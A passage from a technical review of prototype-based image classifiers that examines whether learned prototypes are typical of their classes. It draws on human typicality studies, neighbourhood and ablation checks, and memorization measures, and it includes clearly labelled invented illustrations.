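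Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's usual explanations for these models are misleading. That seems too harsh if it means the explanations are false, because the ten strongest matches are real and affect the score. They are incomplete, and how much this matters depends on how realistic the worst case is. The check allows every combination of similarities within the limits, including combinations that no photograph would produce. A set of matches that fails the check might still determine the class of every real bird photograph. The numbers are therefore large partly because the check requires a guarantee.

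The numbers also vary widely between designs. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to networks that use other similarity measures. The table shows its results for birds, using the same procedure of adding the strongest matches first.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Prototypes needed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9 | 314 |
| Gaussian prototypes | 81.4 | 95 |
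| ProtoPool | 82.5 | 67 |
| TesNet | 86.8 | 58 |
| PIP-Net | 82.7 | 18 |

PIP-Net does well mainly because the weights in its final layer are never negative and mostly zero, so few prototypes can affect any given class. Its similarities also can't exceed 1, which limits the worst case. ProtoPool's 67 is less impressive because its classes share a small pool of prototypes, and 67 is almost a third of that pool. Results also vary widely between images. For PIP-Net, the standard deviation is 38, about twice the average.

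An explanation with 18 prototypes is long, but a person could look through it. In an explanation with 314, no single prototype accounts for much of the decision, so whether any one of them is typical hardly matters to someone who wants to understand that decision.

The guarantee also applies only to the similarity scores. It covers every image whose scores meet the stated conditions, but a user has to judge by eye whether a new image meets them. If the similarity claim fails, the user will often judge wrongly, even though the explanation is formally complete. A set of car headlights could be sufficient for "least auklet" but help little in predicting which birds the model will call auklets.

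## Checking learned prototypes against human typicality judgements

Of the five claims, only the class claim depends on typicality, and testing it means asking people. Most of the research compares people's typicality judgements with the scores of ordinary image classifiers, which have no prototypes to display. Only a few studies have shown learned prototypes to people and asked how good the prototypes are.

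The work on ordinary classifiers is still relevant because ProtoPNet and its successors use such networks as their base. If distances in these networks' latent spaces were unrelated to what people find typical, a learned prototype could be typical only by chance.

### Bananas, pillows and teapots

Lake, Zaremba and colleagues (2015) made an early comparison in *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images*. They picked eight categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and searched Google for 16 new pictures of each, as varied as they could find. Thirty people rated how typical each picture was of its category, using Rosch and Mervis's instructions and seven-point scale. The three networks, OverFeat, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, had learned to sort 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 classes, with no reference to typicality in their training.

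Lake and colleagues read a network's typicality score for a picture off its output. Let $x_i$ be the activations in the last hidden layer and $w_{ij}$ the weights for category $j$. The raw score $y_j$ and the probability $z_j$ are then

$$y_j = \sum_i w_{ij}\,x_i \qquad\qquad z_j = \frac{e^{y_j}}{\sum_k e^{y_k}}$$

If the weights for "teapot" act as a prototype, the raw score $y_j$ measures how similar the picture is to it. The probability $z_j$ also falls when the picture scores highly for other categories, so it should capture the effect of rival categories on typicality. The two did about equally well, with average rank correlations with people's ratings between 0.65 and 0.69 for raw scores and between 0.63 and 0.67 for probabilities. This is only weak evidence that rival categories don't affect typicality, because training for classification shapes the raw scores too.

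The table gives the correlations for the probabilities.

| Category | OverFeat | AlexNet | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Bathtub | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Coffee mug | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Envelope | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Pillow | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Soap dispenser | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Table lamp | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Teapot | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

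People agreed with one another much more closely than the networks agreed with them. When Lake and colleagues split the raters into random halves, the average ratings of the two halves had a correlation of 0.92. This serves as a rough noise ceiling, the best score a model could reach given how far people disagree. (It is slightly too low, because each half has only 15 raters and the average of all 30 is more stable.)

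The figures for single categories are imprecise. With 16 pictures, an observed correlation of 0.67 could reflect a true correlation anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9, and none of the three teapot correlations differs significantly from zero. Choosing varied pictures probably also raised the averages.

OverFeat's typicality ratings for pillows correlate fairly well with people's, but they differ in one important way. People rated rectangular bed pillows as more typical than decorative couch pillows, while OverFeat did the opposite. Lake and colleagues suspect the cause is the training set, which contains surprisingly few bed pillows. A prototype learned from those photographs would probably be a couch pillow, which people would find atypical even though it is typical of the training data.

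Human and OverFeat ratings differed in another way for bananas. People seemed to compare each picture with an ideal, a yellow banana without spots, whereas OverFeat rated a greenish plantain and a spotted banana about as highly as a spotless yellow one. Most real bananas are not perfect, so OverFeat's ratings may have better reflected the average banana.

More accurate classifiers did not agree better with people. GoogLeNet recognised objects much more accurately than the other two, but it has the lowest average in the table. In the ImageNet competitions, groups of GoogLeNets had an error rate of 6.7%, against 14.2% for OverFeat and 16.4% for AlexNet. Feature quality still matters up to a point, since an older classifier built on hand-designed image features averaged only 0.28.

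In another test, closer to a prototype-based classifier, they averaged the activations of 1,300 training pictures per category and used each new picture's similarity to that average as its typicality. This measure predicted people's ratings poorly in the early layers, but the correlation rose with depth and reached the same 0.67 at the top layer. So in the latent space of a network trained only for accuracy, the pictures near the class mean tend to be the ones people call good examples. A prototype vector placed near that mean would have a fair chance of looking typical, but as we have seen, training for accuracy doesn't necessarily place it there.

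### Five pictures at a time

In *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments*, Inbar and Golan (2025) tested the accounts of typicality on a much larger scale. They reanalysed an experiment in which 30 to 33 people saw five pictures from a category and chose the most and least typical. After removing categories with doubtful pictures, they had 785 categories, each with a single set of five pictures.

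They took latent spaces from five vision transformers, each trained in a different way, and combined each space with three ways of scoring typicality: closeness to the class mean, summed similarity to the stored members of the class, and position along the direction that best separates the class from others. This gave 15 models. To turn scores into choices, they assumed that people are more likely to pick a pair of pictures the further apart the two scores are. If the pictures have scores $s_1, \dots, s_5$, the probability that someone picks $b$ as most typical and $w$ as least typical is

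$$P(b,w) = \frac{\exp(s_b - s_w)}{\sum_{b' \neq w'} \exp(s_{b'} - s_{w'})}$$

Five pictures allow 20 such pairs, so random guessing gets both choices right 5% of the time. The best of the 15 models reached 15.3%. Inbar and Golan estimated the noise ceiling at 32.75% by predicting each person's choices from everyone else's. The best model's score was therefore a little over a third of the way from chance to the ceiling.

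The model that best matched people's choices scored pictures by their closeness to the class mean in the latent space of a network trained to classify ImageNet. The models that used the separating direction were clearly the best at classification, but they matched people's choices less well. This is expected from the difference between discriminative and generative prototypes, although the evidence is not strong, because the best-matching model's lead over its competitors was often not statistically significant.

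Inbar and Golan simulated participants who followed one of the 15 models exactly. In each simulation, only the model that had produced the choices reached the ceiling, so identical predictions can't explain why the models did about equally well with real participants. If real people judged typicality in one of these 15 ways, the experiment would probably have shown which. They seem to judge it in some other way, or to use a latent space that none of the five networks has.

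The gap between Lake and colleagues' correlation of 0.67 and Inbar and Golan's success rate of 15.3% is smaller than it looks, because Lake and colleagues had an easier task. They predicted the average rating of 30 people, in which individual quirks mostly cancel out, for pictures selected to differ, whereas Inbar and Golan predicted one person's pair of choices.

### The same network at 0.67 and 0.14

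*How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?* (Vemuri, Shah and Varma, 2024) found weaker agreement between vision models and people. Across 27 categories such as birds, fabrics and kitchen utensils, the models' average correlations with human typicality judgements ranged from 0.01 to 0.15. AlexNet's was 0.14, compared with 0.67 in the earlier study.

The task explains much of this difference. Lake and colleagues compared individual pictures of teapots, while Vemuri and colleagues compared kinds of things, such as robins and penguins. Vemuri and colleagues also measured typicality with a naming task, in which 250 people listed as many members of a category as they could in 30 seconds. How often people name the robin depends partly on how quickly the word comes to mind, which a photograph of a robin doesn't show. Language models, which learn from text, did better on the same categories,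 averaging up to 0.43. The best pairing of a language model with a vision model reached 0.50, but that figure is somewhat inflated because Vemuri and colleagues fitted the weights of each pairing to the same data they tested it on.

Ratings of individual pictures are the more relevant measure for checking a classifier's prototypes, because the user sees one picture of a robin and wants to know about robins in general. Vemuri and colleagues normally averaged at least 20 pictures of each bird species before comparing it with the category. When they used one randomly chosen picture per species in a pilot test, the correlation with human typicality for the network VGG-19 varied from −0.25 to 0.47 over 100 draws, compared with 0.24 for the averages. A displayed prototype is also a single picture, so a network whose latent space follows human typicality on average can still show an atypical one.

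In *What is the doggest dog?*, Filus and Domańska (2025) looked for the most and least typical members of everyday categories according to 42 ImageNet-trained networks. The networks largely agreed with one another, and Filus and Domańska report that the networks also largely agreed with people. The agreement among networks is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they all learned from the same photographs. A shortage of bed pillows in those photographs, for example, would bias all 42 in the same direction.

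None of this research involved learned prototypes. It shows that the latent spaces of ordinary classifiers contain a good deal of information about typicality, at least for pictures of everyday objects. Whether a particular classifier's prototypes are typical depends on where training and projection have put them in its latent space, and checking this requires showing them to people.

### Heart traces rated by medical students

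The most direct test so far uses electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity as a set of curves. In *ProtoSSL*, Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) designed a network that learns its prototypes before it is trained on any labels, because labelled medical data are often scarce and prototypes learned for one task don't readily transfer to another.

ProtoSSL starts with 1,000 prototype vectors and 8.1 million unlabelled ECGs. For each ECG, the network computes a list of similarities, one for each prototype. Training makes these lists alike for ECGs from the same patient and different for ECGs from different patients. The prototypes therefore have to capture patterns that recur in the data, whatever the diagnosis.

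Labels come in only when someone wants to use the prototypes for a particular task. For prototype $k$ and diagnosis $l$, let $a^{+}$ be the average similarity between the prototype and the ECGs with that diagnosis, $a^{-}$ the average for the ECGs without it, and $v^{+}$ and $v^{-}$ the variances of the similarities in the two groups. Song and colleagues calculate

$$q_{kl} = \frac{a^{+} - a^{-}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(v^{+} + v^{-})}}$$

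and give each diagnosis 14 prototypes so that the total of these values is as high as possible. Projection then works as in ProtoPNet, with one-second segments of labelled ECGs as the patches. The value $q_{kl}$ rewards prototypes for telling diagnoses apart, so this method doesn't do without discrimination. It applies discrimination only to choose among patterns that it found without labels.

The comparison model learned its prototypes with labels from the start, using cross-entropy, a cluster loss, a separation loss and two other terms. Seven final-year medical students at one American university saw prototypes from both models, without knowing which model each came from. They judged 20 cases, five for each of four diagnoses: heart attacks affecting the front wall of the heart, two kinds of conduction block, and premature beats. For each case they also saw each prototype next to the patient's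 ECG and judged whether the two matched. The table shows how often they answered yes.

| Question | Learned without labels | Learned with labels | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a good example of the predicted diagnosis? | 91.4% | 66.4% | 25.0 (14.3 to 35.7) |
| Is this a convincing match between the prototype and the test ECG? | 82.9% | 67.9% | 15.0 (5.0 to 25.0) |

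The model with the lower ratings was more accurate. Its area under the ROC curve, averaged over diagnoses, was 0.900 on this dataset, compared with 0.881 for ProtoSSL (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Song and colleagues conclude that training with labels may favour patterns that help classification but are less clear examples of a diagnosis.

### How far seven students can take us

The reported p-value for both questions is 0.0156, or $2/2^7$. This is the lowest value the test can produce with seven participants, and it occurs only if all seven favour the same model. The direction of the result was therefore the same for every student, although they often disagreed about individual ECGs. Fleiss' kappa was 0.29, which means that two students gave the same answer about 75% of the time, compared with about 65% expected by chance given how often they answered yes overall.

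The number of prototypes is a bigger limitation than the number of students. The confidence intervals cover how the result might change with seven other students looking at the same 20 cases, but not how it might change with other prototypes. Each model showed one prototype per case, so students saw at most 20 of its prototypes, and fewer if any repeated. The average student accepted about 18 of ProtoSSL's 20 and 13 of the other model's. Two or three very poor prototypes, each shown in a couple of cases, could account for that difference.

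Song and colleagues also used only patients whom both models had diagnosed correctly, and they selected ECGs with one dominant pattern. A clear test case probably matches a clear prototype, so both percentages may be higher than for prototypes picked at random from the two models. Song and colleagues acknowledge that using only correct predictions may make explanations look better than they are in practice.

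The main confound is the amount of data. ProtoSSL learned its prototypes from 8.1 million ECGs, whereas its competitor learned from the labelled dataset alone. The extra data alone could therefore explain the better prototypes, regardless of labels. Song and colleagues also trained a model that learned prototypes with labels on the same large collection and used the same assignment step, which would help separate the two explanations. They included this model in their accuracy comparisons but did not show its prototypes to the students.

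The students also never saw the prototypes of the fine-tuned version, which trains ProtoSSL's prototypes further with labels and was the most accurate of all, at 0.911. If students found these prototypes worse than ProtoSSL's original ones, the labels would be the likely cause, because both versions had the same pretraining. If students found them just as good, accuracy and typicality would not conflict here.

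In one example, students found a less typical prototype at least as convincing a match for the patient's ECG. The patient had a heart attack, and all seven students accepted ProtoSSL's prototype as a good example of the diagnosis. Five accepted the other model's prototype, which showed the characteristic rise in the curve less clearly. When the students judged how well each prototype matched the patient's own ECG, six accepted ProtoSSL's and all seven accepted the other model's.

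Even with millions of ECGs for pretraining, the example shown to a user must come from the labelled data. Song and colleagues warn that when a diagnosis has only a few labelled examples, the nearest one may be atypical or noisy, or may show only one form of a varied condition.

### Mammograms and snowmobiles

*Human-Aligned Deep Learning* (Carloni, 2025) describes a study, first published in 2022, that trained ProtoPNet to tell benign from malignant breast masses in X-ray images. A radiologist with 16 years of experience rated each prototype from 1 to 5. She found about 88% of the malignant prototypes acceptable but only 50% of the benign ones. After pruning, the model had 18 malignant and 11 benign prototypes, so these percentages are based on few images and one person's opinion.

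They also don't quite measure typicality, because the question was how *specific* each prototype was to its class. A smooth, unremarkable mass may be very typical of benign masses and still be unspecific if some malignant ones look like it. The radiologist explained that a suspicious outline is easy to see and justifies further tests even if it appears in only one view, whereas calling a mass benign requires a careful look at both views. So a patch from a single view may not be enough to show that a mass is benign, however typical it is.

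(Carloni also reports average scores of 4.4 for malignant and 2.8 for benign prototypes. The formula counts each rating in proportion to its size, so ratings of 1 and 5 would average 4.3 instead of 3. The ordinary averages must therefore be lower, unless all the ratings in a group were the same.)

The radiologist compared regions of 30 test images with the prototypes they had matched most strongly, and considered 20 of the pairs clinically similar. The model classified only 68.5% of the test images correctly, so poor prototypes may be partly due to the network not having learned the task very well.

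*Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2022) tested a ProtoPNet that classified 97.0% of test photographs correctly in a dataset with 30 easily distinguished classes. Fifteen people judged whether each prototype from ten of these classes was useful for identifying its class. Only 27% of the prototypes were fully useful. The figure for ProtoTree was 20%. Among the ten prototypes for "snowmobile", two showed the whole vehicle and three showed background.

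If "fully useful" means that all 15 people agreed, 27% is not as bad as it sounds. If each person independently had a 90% chance of accepting a prototype, all 15 would accept it only about 21% of the time.

The same people also saw a class's prototypes together and guessed which of the ten classes they belonged to. For ProtoPNet, they were right 98% of the time. This is consistent with the low usefulness of the individual prototypes. If each of ten prototypes had a 27% chance of identifying the class, independently of the others, at least one would do so in $1 - 0.73^{10} = 96\%$ of cases. A user can therefore recognise a class from a set of mostly poor examples. For ProtoTree, people were right only 55% of the time, because the prototypes along a path through its decision tree often come from other classes.

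Guessing among ten very different classes is an easy test. A picture of snow and a ski is enough to identify the class as snowmobiles, but it wouldn't show anyone what snowmobiles usually look like.

### Random members as a baseline

None of the three studies of learned prototypes compared them with ordinary members of the class, so we can't tell from the ECG study whether either model picked better examples than chance. If the medical students would have accepted 90% of randomly chosen ECGs with the right diagnosis, the prototypes learned with labels would be worse than random picks, and ProtoSSL's would be no better than random. If the students would have accepted only 50%, both models' prototypes would be better than random picks.

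A better test mixes each displayed prototype with four random training pictures of the same class. People who don't know where the pictures came from then choose the most typical and the least typical of the five. A prototype that is an average member of its class will be chosen as most typical in a fifth of the sets and as least typical in another fifth. If $B$ and $W$ are the proportions of sets in which people choose the prototype as most and least typical, the score $B - W$ should be zero for an average member, positive for a typical one and negative for an atypical one.

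Forced choices avoid the problem that people who find a picture equally typical may rate it differently, one as a "good example" and another as "acceptable". They are also efficient. Choosing the most and least typical of five pictures settles seven of the ten pairwise comparisons, leaving only the order of the middle three unknown.

Patch prototypes need two tests, one with whole photographs and one with patches of the same size. The invented results below for the three robin prototypes show why. Each cell gives the percentages of sets in which people chose the prototype as the best and as the worst.

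| Prototype | Whole photograph (best, worst) | Patch (best, worst) |
|---|---|---|
| Adult robin | 34, 8 | 31, 10 |
| Juvenile robin | 3, 62 | 12, 35 |
| Bare branch | 21, 19 | 0, 88 |

The branch comes from a photograph of an ordinary robin, so a test with whole photographs would not reveal the problem. The juvenile looks less odd as a patch, because its head has much the same shape as an adult's. If the program cuts out the other four patches at random positions, many will show only leaves or sky, and almost any prototype that includes part of a bird will seem more typical. A stricter test would use only patches that show some of the bird.

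The sample size depends mainly on the number of prototypes. For an average member, $B - W$ has a variance of $0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4$ per judgement. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true average of 0.2 (chosen as best in 30% of sets and as worst in 10%), a study needs about

$$\left(\frac{2.8 \times \sqrt{0.4}}{0.2}\right)^2 \approx 78$$

independent sets, each with a different prototype. Showing the same 20 prototypes to more people is no substitute, since those judgements share the same pictures. Averages can also hide what matters most. A classifier with half its prototypes very typical and half very atypical would average about zero, so researchers should report the scores of individual prototypes too. For that, each prototype needs a few dozen judgements and several different groups of companions.

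Finally, the study needs a noise ceiling, which measures how well the other participants' choices predict each person's choice, as in Inbar and Golan's analysis. If the result is close to 5%, people share no idea of which members are typical, and every prototype will score around zero however good or bad it is. A finding of "no difference from random members" would then be uninformative.

This is a danger with specialised classes, because few people know what a typical clay-coloured sparrow looks like. Researchers can recruit birdwatchers, or they can first show every rater a large random sample of the class. Lake and colleagues did something similar by showing all 16 pictures of a category before anyone rated them. The two solutions measure typicality against different populations. Birdwatchers compare the prototype with sparrows they have seen outdoors, while newcomers compare it with the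 training photographs they have just seen. If a training set contained hardly any bed pillows, the two methods would give different ratings, and the difference would reveal a bias in the data.

### What a high score would establish

A high score on this test means that people who know the class find the prototype more typical than most of its members, which supports the claim about the class. If only the patch scored high, the claim should cover only that part of the object.

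The other four claims don't depend on typicality, so a high typicality score doesn't support any of them, and a low score isn't a reason to delete a prototype. The students' judgements of matches between ECGs are evidence about the similarity claim, but only for matches from correct diagnoses.

### Familiar robins and ideal robins

People's choices may reflect something other than typicality. They may pick the picture that looks most familiar, perhaps because it resembles those in books and on greeting cards. Or they may pick the one closest to an ideal, as they seem to have done with bananas. The medical students were encouraged to do something similar when they were asked for a "clear and clinically appropriate" example, which describes a textbook ECG better than an average patient's.

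The objection about familiarity is weaker for pictures of a single kind of thing than for odd numbers. If people find red-breasted robins familiar because most of the robins they have seen had red breasts, their familiarity reflects how common red breasts are among robins, which is what the class claim is about. But familiarity can mislead when the examples people have seen are unrepresentative. Researchers can control for this by teaching participants an unfamiliar species from a sample in which the frequency of each appearance is known. Rosch and Mervis did much the same with letter strings, for which participants could not have had prior preferences. If people still preferred prototypes that were rare in the sample, familiarity with the sample couldn't be the reason.

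Ideals are harder to deal with, because training for accuracy can produce exaggerated prototypes and people may prefer exaggerated examples. The reddest robin could then score highest even though few robins are that red, and it would mislead anyone who took it as the usual appearance of the class.

Researchers could expose such cases by asking participants, after they choose the best example, to estimate how many robins out of 100 look roughly like each picture. A common-looking adult should do well on both questions, while the reddest adult should do well on the first and poorly on the second. The reddest adult might still be the better picture for a field guide, but the frequency estimate is better evidence of whether robins usually look like this, and a researcher can check it by counting similar birds in the training photographs.

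## Checking a prototype against the training examples around it

Checking a prototype against the training examples near it takes less work than asking people. A program can sort the training photographs by their distance from the prototype vector and display the nearest ones. For a patch prototype, a photograph's distance is the distance between the prototype and the photograph's closest patch.

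The nearest photographs are good evidence of what the prototype vector responds to. If the juvenile robin's neighbours are all young birds, the vector probably responds to something that young birds share. The neighbours also show how much of the class lies close to the prototype. They can't show whether people would find it typical, because nearness is measured in the network's latent space. Training also pulls the training photographs towards the prototypes of their class, so the checks are worth repeating on photographs not used in training.

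### Four checks on the robin prototypes

Suppose a training set has 200 photographs of robins and 1,800 of nine other species, and a separate test set has the same mix. Ten of the robins in each set are juveniles. On the test set, the full model recognises 170 robins and mistakes 60 other birds for robins. The table gives invented results for four checks: the mix of classes among the nearest photographs, the share of the class within a fixed radius, the local density, and the effect of removing or swapping the prototype. A swap replaces the prototype vector with the vector for the head patch of an adult that people rated as more typical.

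| Check | Adult robin | Juvenile robin | Bare branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robins among the 20 nearest photographs | 19 | 9 | 12 |
| Robin photographs within a radius of 0.3 | 62% | 5% | 35% |
| Photographs of other birds within the same radius | 0.5% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Distance to the fifth-nearest robin | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Robins recognised after removal (170 before) | 149 | 163 | 166 |
| Robins recognised after a swap | 171 | 164 | 172 |
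| Other birds called robins after removal (60 before) | 58 | 57 | 22 |
| Other birds called robins after a swap | 59 | 61 | 25 |

Robins make up a tenth of the dataset, so 20 random photographs would include about two robins. All three prototypes, even the branch, have many more robins than that among their neighbours. The juvenile has the most mixed neighbourhood because the young of several species are speckled. A pruning rule that required at least half of the neighbours to be robins would delete the juvenile and keep the branch.

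The share of a class's training examples within a given radius of a prototype measures how much of the class the prototype covers. This share means little without the same figure for other birds, because a large enough radius includes every photograph. By this check too, the branch prototype looks more representative of robins than the juvenile one does.

Local density helps distinguish a rare subgroup from an isolated oddity. The juvenile has only ten robins within the radius, but its fifth-nearest neighbour is almost as close as the adult's. An albino robin's might be at a distance of 0.5. The branch has the closest neighbours of all, since blurred branches look much alike. Comparing these distances directly is safer than converting them to densities, because in 128 dimensions a distance 1.2 times as large corresponds to a density about 14 billion times lower.

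Without the adult prototype, the model misses 21 more robins, but replacing it with another adult changes almost nothing. Without the juvenile prototype, the model misses seven more, and replacing it with an adult lets the model recognize only one of them. If the missed birds are all young, the juvenile prototype is useful because it is atypical. Removing the branch prototype makes the model miss four more robins but prevents 38 false alarms, so the model is better without it.

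These figures apply only if the rest of the model stays fixed. Retraining the final layer can recover much of the accuracy lost when prototypes are changed, as it did in the bird classifiers with car prototypes. Running the check without retraining measures how much the model depends on a prototype now, and repeating it with retraining tests whether the other prototypes could replace it.

### Automatic scores

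In *From Confusion to Clarity*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) automate checks of this kind with ProtoScore, a benchmark for prototypes that represent whole inputs, especially time series. The benchmark gives a model nine scores between 0 and 1 and averages them.

Two of the scores directly concern typicality. Correctness is the share of training examples that receive the same output as their prototype. To calculate input completeness, the program divides each class into clusters in latent space and finds the share of clusters that have a representative prototype, meaning one that is closer to the cluster's centre than the cluster's members are on average.

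Monke and colleagues trained five versions of each of two methods on a dataset of heart traces. In three versions of one method, the prototypes agreed with the model's outputs on every example (a correctness of 1.00) but represented none of the clusters (an input completeness of 0.00). This failure is easy to miss in the overall score, which is an average, because these versions scored 0.56 to 0.59, not far below the other method's 0.65 to 0.68.

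A prototype copied from a real example could pass or fail input completeness largely by chance, because members of a high-dimensional cluster are nearly all equally far from its centre. Another score, confidence, is $\exp(-\bar{d})$, where $\bar{d}$ is the average distance from an example to its closest prototype. Doubling every distance in the latent space could lower confidence from 0.61 to 0.37 without changing which prototype is closest to each example.

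ProtoScore also excludes methods that place prototypes near the boundary between classes, on the grounds that these prototypes don't represent the dataset. This is reasonable for a measure of representativeness, but it means a good score gives no evidence of whether such prototypes help users.

### Several pictures for one prototype

The picture of a juvenile robin doesn't show on its own what the prototype responds to, which might be speckles, the shape of a young bird's head, or the leaves behind it. The training examples nearest the prototype can help to narrow this down. If they are ordinary adults, the vector probably responds to something that all robins share, and projection happened to pick an unusual bird. If they are other juveniles, the prototype stands for a subgroup.

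Comparing several pictures also helps rule out coincidences. Suppose an irrelevant property of the juvenile's picture, such as the bird facing left, occurs in half of all patches. The chance that five other patches all share it is 1 in 32. More pictures don't help when two properties always occur together. If every juvenile in the dataset sits among leaves, more pictures of juveniles won't show whether the prototype responds to the speckles or the leaves.

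Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, built this idea into a network. Their method, ProtoConcepts, turns each prototype from a point into a ball with centre $c$ and radius $r$. In the version for ProtoPNet, the similarity of a patch $z$ is

$$s(z) = \min\left(\log\frac{\lVert z-c\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-c\rVert^2+\epsilon},\;\; \log\frac{r+1}{r+\epsilon}\right)$$

where $r$ is in units of squared distance. The second term caps the similarity, so every patch inside the ball gets the same score. Any training patch in the ball is therefore an equally accurate picture of the prototype, and the method can show several of them and skip projection.

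Training penalises large balls and replaces ProtoPNet's cluster cost with one that uses the $k$ closest prototypes of the correct class. The ProtoPNet version has ten prototypes per class and sets $k$ to 10, so every training photograph pulls on all ten prototypes of its class, not just the closest.

Ma and colleagues tried three starting radii with ProtoPool, whose shared pool had 202 prototypes. With a radius of 4.0, only about 61 balls contained any training patches, and pruning the empty ones and retraining the final layer lowered accuracy from 85.4% to 81.5%. With 5.0, all 202 contained patches and accuracy stayed at about 85%. But a ball that is too large takes in patches with so little in common that comparing them no longer helps explain them.

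In one example, a ProtoPNet prototype for male ruby-throated hummingbirds shows a red throat, so a user would naturally conclude that the red matters. The corresponding ProtoConcepts prototype includes both red and grey throats, which suggests that it responds more broadly to a grey head and the transition to a white breast. This doesn't show what the ProtoPNet prototype responds to, because the two prototypes come from separately trained networks.

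Ma and colleagues also ran a user study with ten test photographs. For each photograph, participants saw explanations for the model's two highest-scoring species and had to guess which of them the model had predicted. The group shown ProtoConcepts explanations was right 62.1% of the time and the group shown ProtoPNet explanations 51.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The difference between the groups was statistically significant ($p = 0.003$), and the ProtoPNet group didn't do significantly better than guessing.

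With the extra pictures, participants gave about one more correct answer in ten. The p-value reflects the 49 responses in each group but not the choice of ten photographs, and a different ten might give a different gap. The study also changed both the network and the number of pictures. To isolate the effect of the pictures, a study could show some participants one patch per ball and others several patches from the same balls.

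### One point for a whole class

A prototype is a single point, and even a well-placed one may not summarise a class such as robins, which includes both adults and juveniles. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks*, tested how well a single point per class predicts human decisions. They asked 2,570 people to sort 10,000 small photographs into ten categories, such as bird and truck, and collected 511,400 judgements, about 50 for each photograph.

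They then predicted how often people would choose each category, using prototype models based on category means and exemplar models based on summed similarity. If $S_k$ is the photograph's similarity to category $k$, the predicted share of people who choose category $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{S_i^{\gamma}}{\sum_k S_k^{\gamma}}$$

where a larger $\gamma$ makes the choices more decisive. The researchers ran the models on five representations of the photographs: raw pixels, hand-designed features, the features of a network trained without labels, and those of two classifiers, AlexNet and DenseNet.

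The representation mattered much more than the type of model. The classifiers' features predicted people's choices far better than the other three representations. Within each representation, the better prototype models did about as well as the exemplar models, although most laboratory studies with simple artificial stimuli had favoured exemplars. Simulations may explain the difference. With complex categories in few dimensions, the exemplar model outperformed the prototype model as the number of training examples grew, but with many dimensions and many examples, the two did equally well.

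Battleday and colleagues note that classifiers learn features that allow simple boundaries between classes, which could favour prototype models. They add that the same pattern held for raw pixels and hand-designed features.

The result shows that one point can summarize a varied class well, but it gives only limited support for reading a network's prototype this way. The point in these models was the category mean, and training a network for accuracy need not put a prototype there. The successful models also learned from people's choices how much weight to give each dimension, whereas ProtoPNet uses unweighted distances. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths report in their later review, *From convolutional neural networks to models of higher-level cognition (and back again)*, that the most successful models of human similarity and categorization all adjusted the network's features to fit people's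 judgments better. The nearest neighbours by unweighted distance may therefore differ from those people would choose.

The task also required people to name categories, not to judge how typical a photograph was.

### Ranking training examples without prototypes

Researchers can also rank the training examples by typicality and see where a displayed prototype falls in the ranking. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, compared five ways to rank examples for ordinary classifiers.

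| Measure | A picture ranks as typical if |
|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | only a large change to its pixels alters the model's output |
| Holdout retraining | the output barely changes when training continues on data without the picture |
| Ensemble agreement | models trained on different subsets give it similar outputs |
| Model confidence | those models are confident about it |
| Private training | a model recognises it even after training with heavy noise that hides individual examples |

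The five rankings were strongly correlated, but they disagreed about some pictures. Pictures that the ensemble classified confidently but that did poorly on robustness, retraining and private training were often mislabelled or ambiguous. Carlini and colleagues call these memorized exceptions. Pictures that did poorly only on private training formed uncommon but genuine subgroups. In a dataset of handwritten digits, one subgroup contained every 1 in the training set that had serifs. The juvenile robins would probably appear in a group like this, and a wren labelled "robin" would probably be among the memorized exceptions.

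The rankings also agreed fairly well with people's judgements. About 400 people saw grids of nine random pictures from one class and picked either the best or the worst. When 50 people saw the same grids, they agreed on the worst picture 80% of the time but on the best only 27% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Human ratings may therefore be more useful for identifying poor prototypes than for confirming good ones.

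Atypical pictures can also be more useful for training. A classifier trained on only the 5,000 least typical digits, as ranked by adversarial robustness, reached nearly 99% accuracy. On a harder dataset of small colour photographs, moderately typical pictures made the best training set of 5,000, partly because many of the least typical ones were misleading or mislabelled.

Feldman introduced a later measure, the memorization score, in 2020. It is the probability that a model classifies a training example correctly if it was trained on that example, minus the probability if it was not. A robin that looks like many others scores near zero, because a model can learn to recognise it from the others. *APEX* (2026) notes that high scores tend to occur for atypical or difficult examples, and that unusual but valid examples differ from noisy ones. More photographs of young robins would help a model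 recognise a juvenile, but they wouldn't correct the label of a wren misfiled as a robin. Both the juvenile and the wren can have high scores, so the score alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

Estimating the memorization score requires training thousands of models. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) cites a rank correlation of 0.78 between memorization and EL2N, a score that takes less compute and is based on the size of a model's error early in training. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) proposes another substitute, which measures how well the training data cover a point and needs only one trained model. Its scores were negatively correlated with memorization on a dataset with 100 classes, as expected if models mostly memorize examples in thinly covered regions.

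All these measures rank whole examples, so they would miss the bare branch, as ratings of whole photographs would. They are more useful for prototypes that represent whole images.

### Which examples changed a prediction

The memorization score measures an example's effect on itself. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) describes a natural extension, the effect of training example $i$ on the prediction for another example $j$:

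$$I(i \to j) = P(j \text{ correct} \mid i \text{ included}) - P(j \text{ correct} \mid i \text{ left out})$$

Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought to deep networks in 2017, estimate such effects without retraining.

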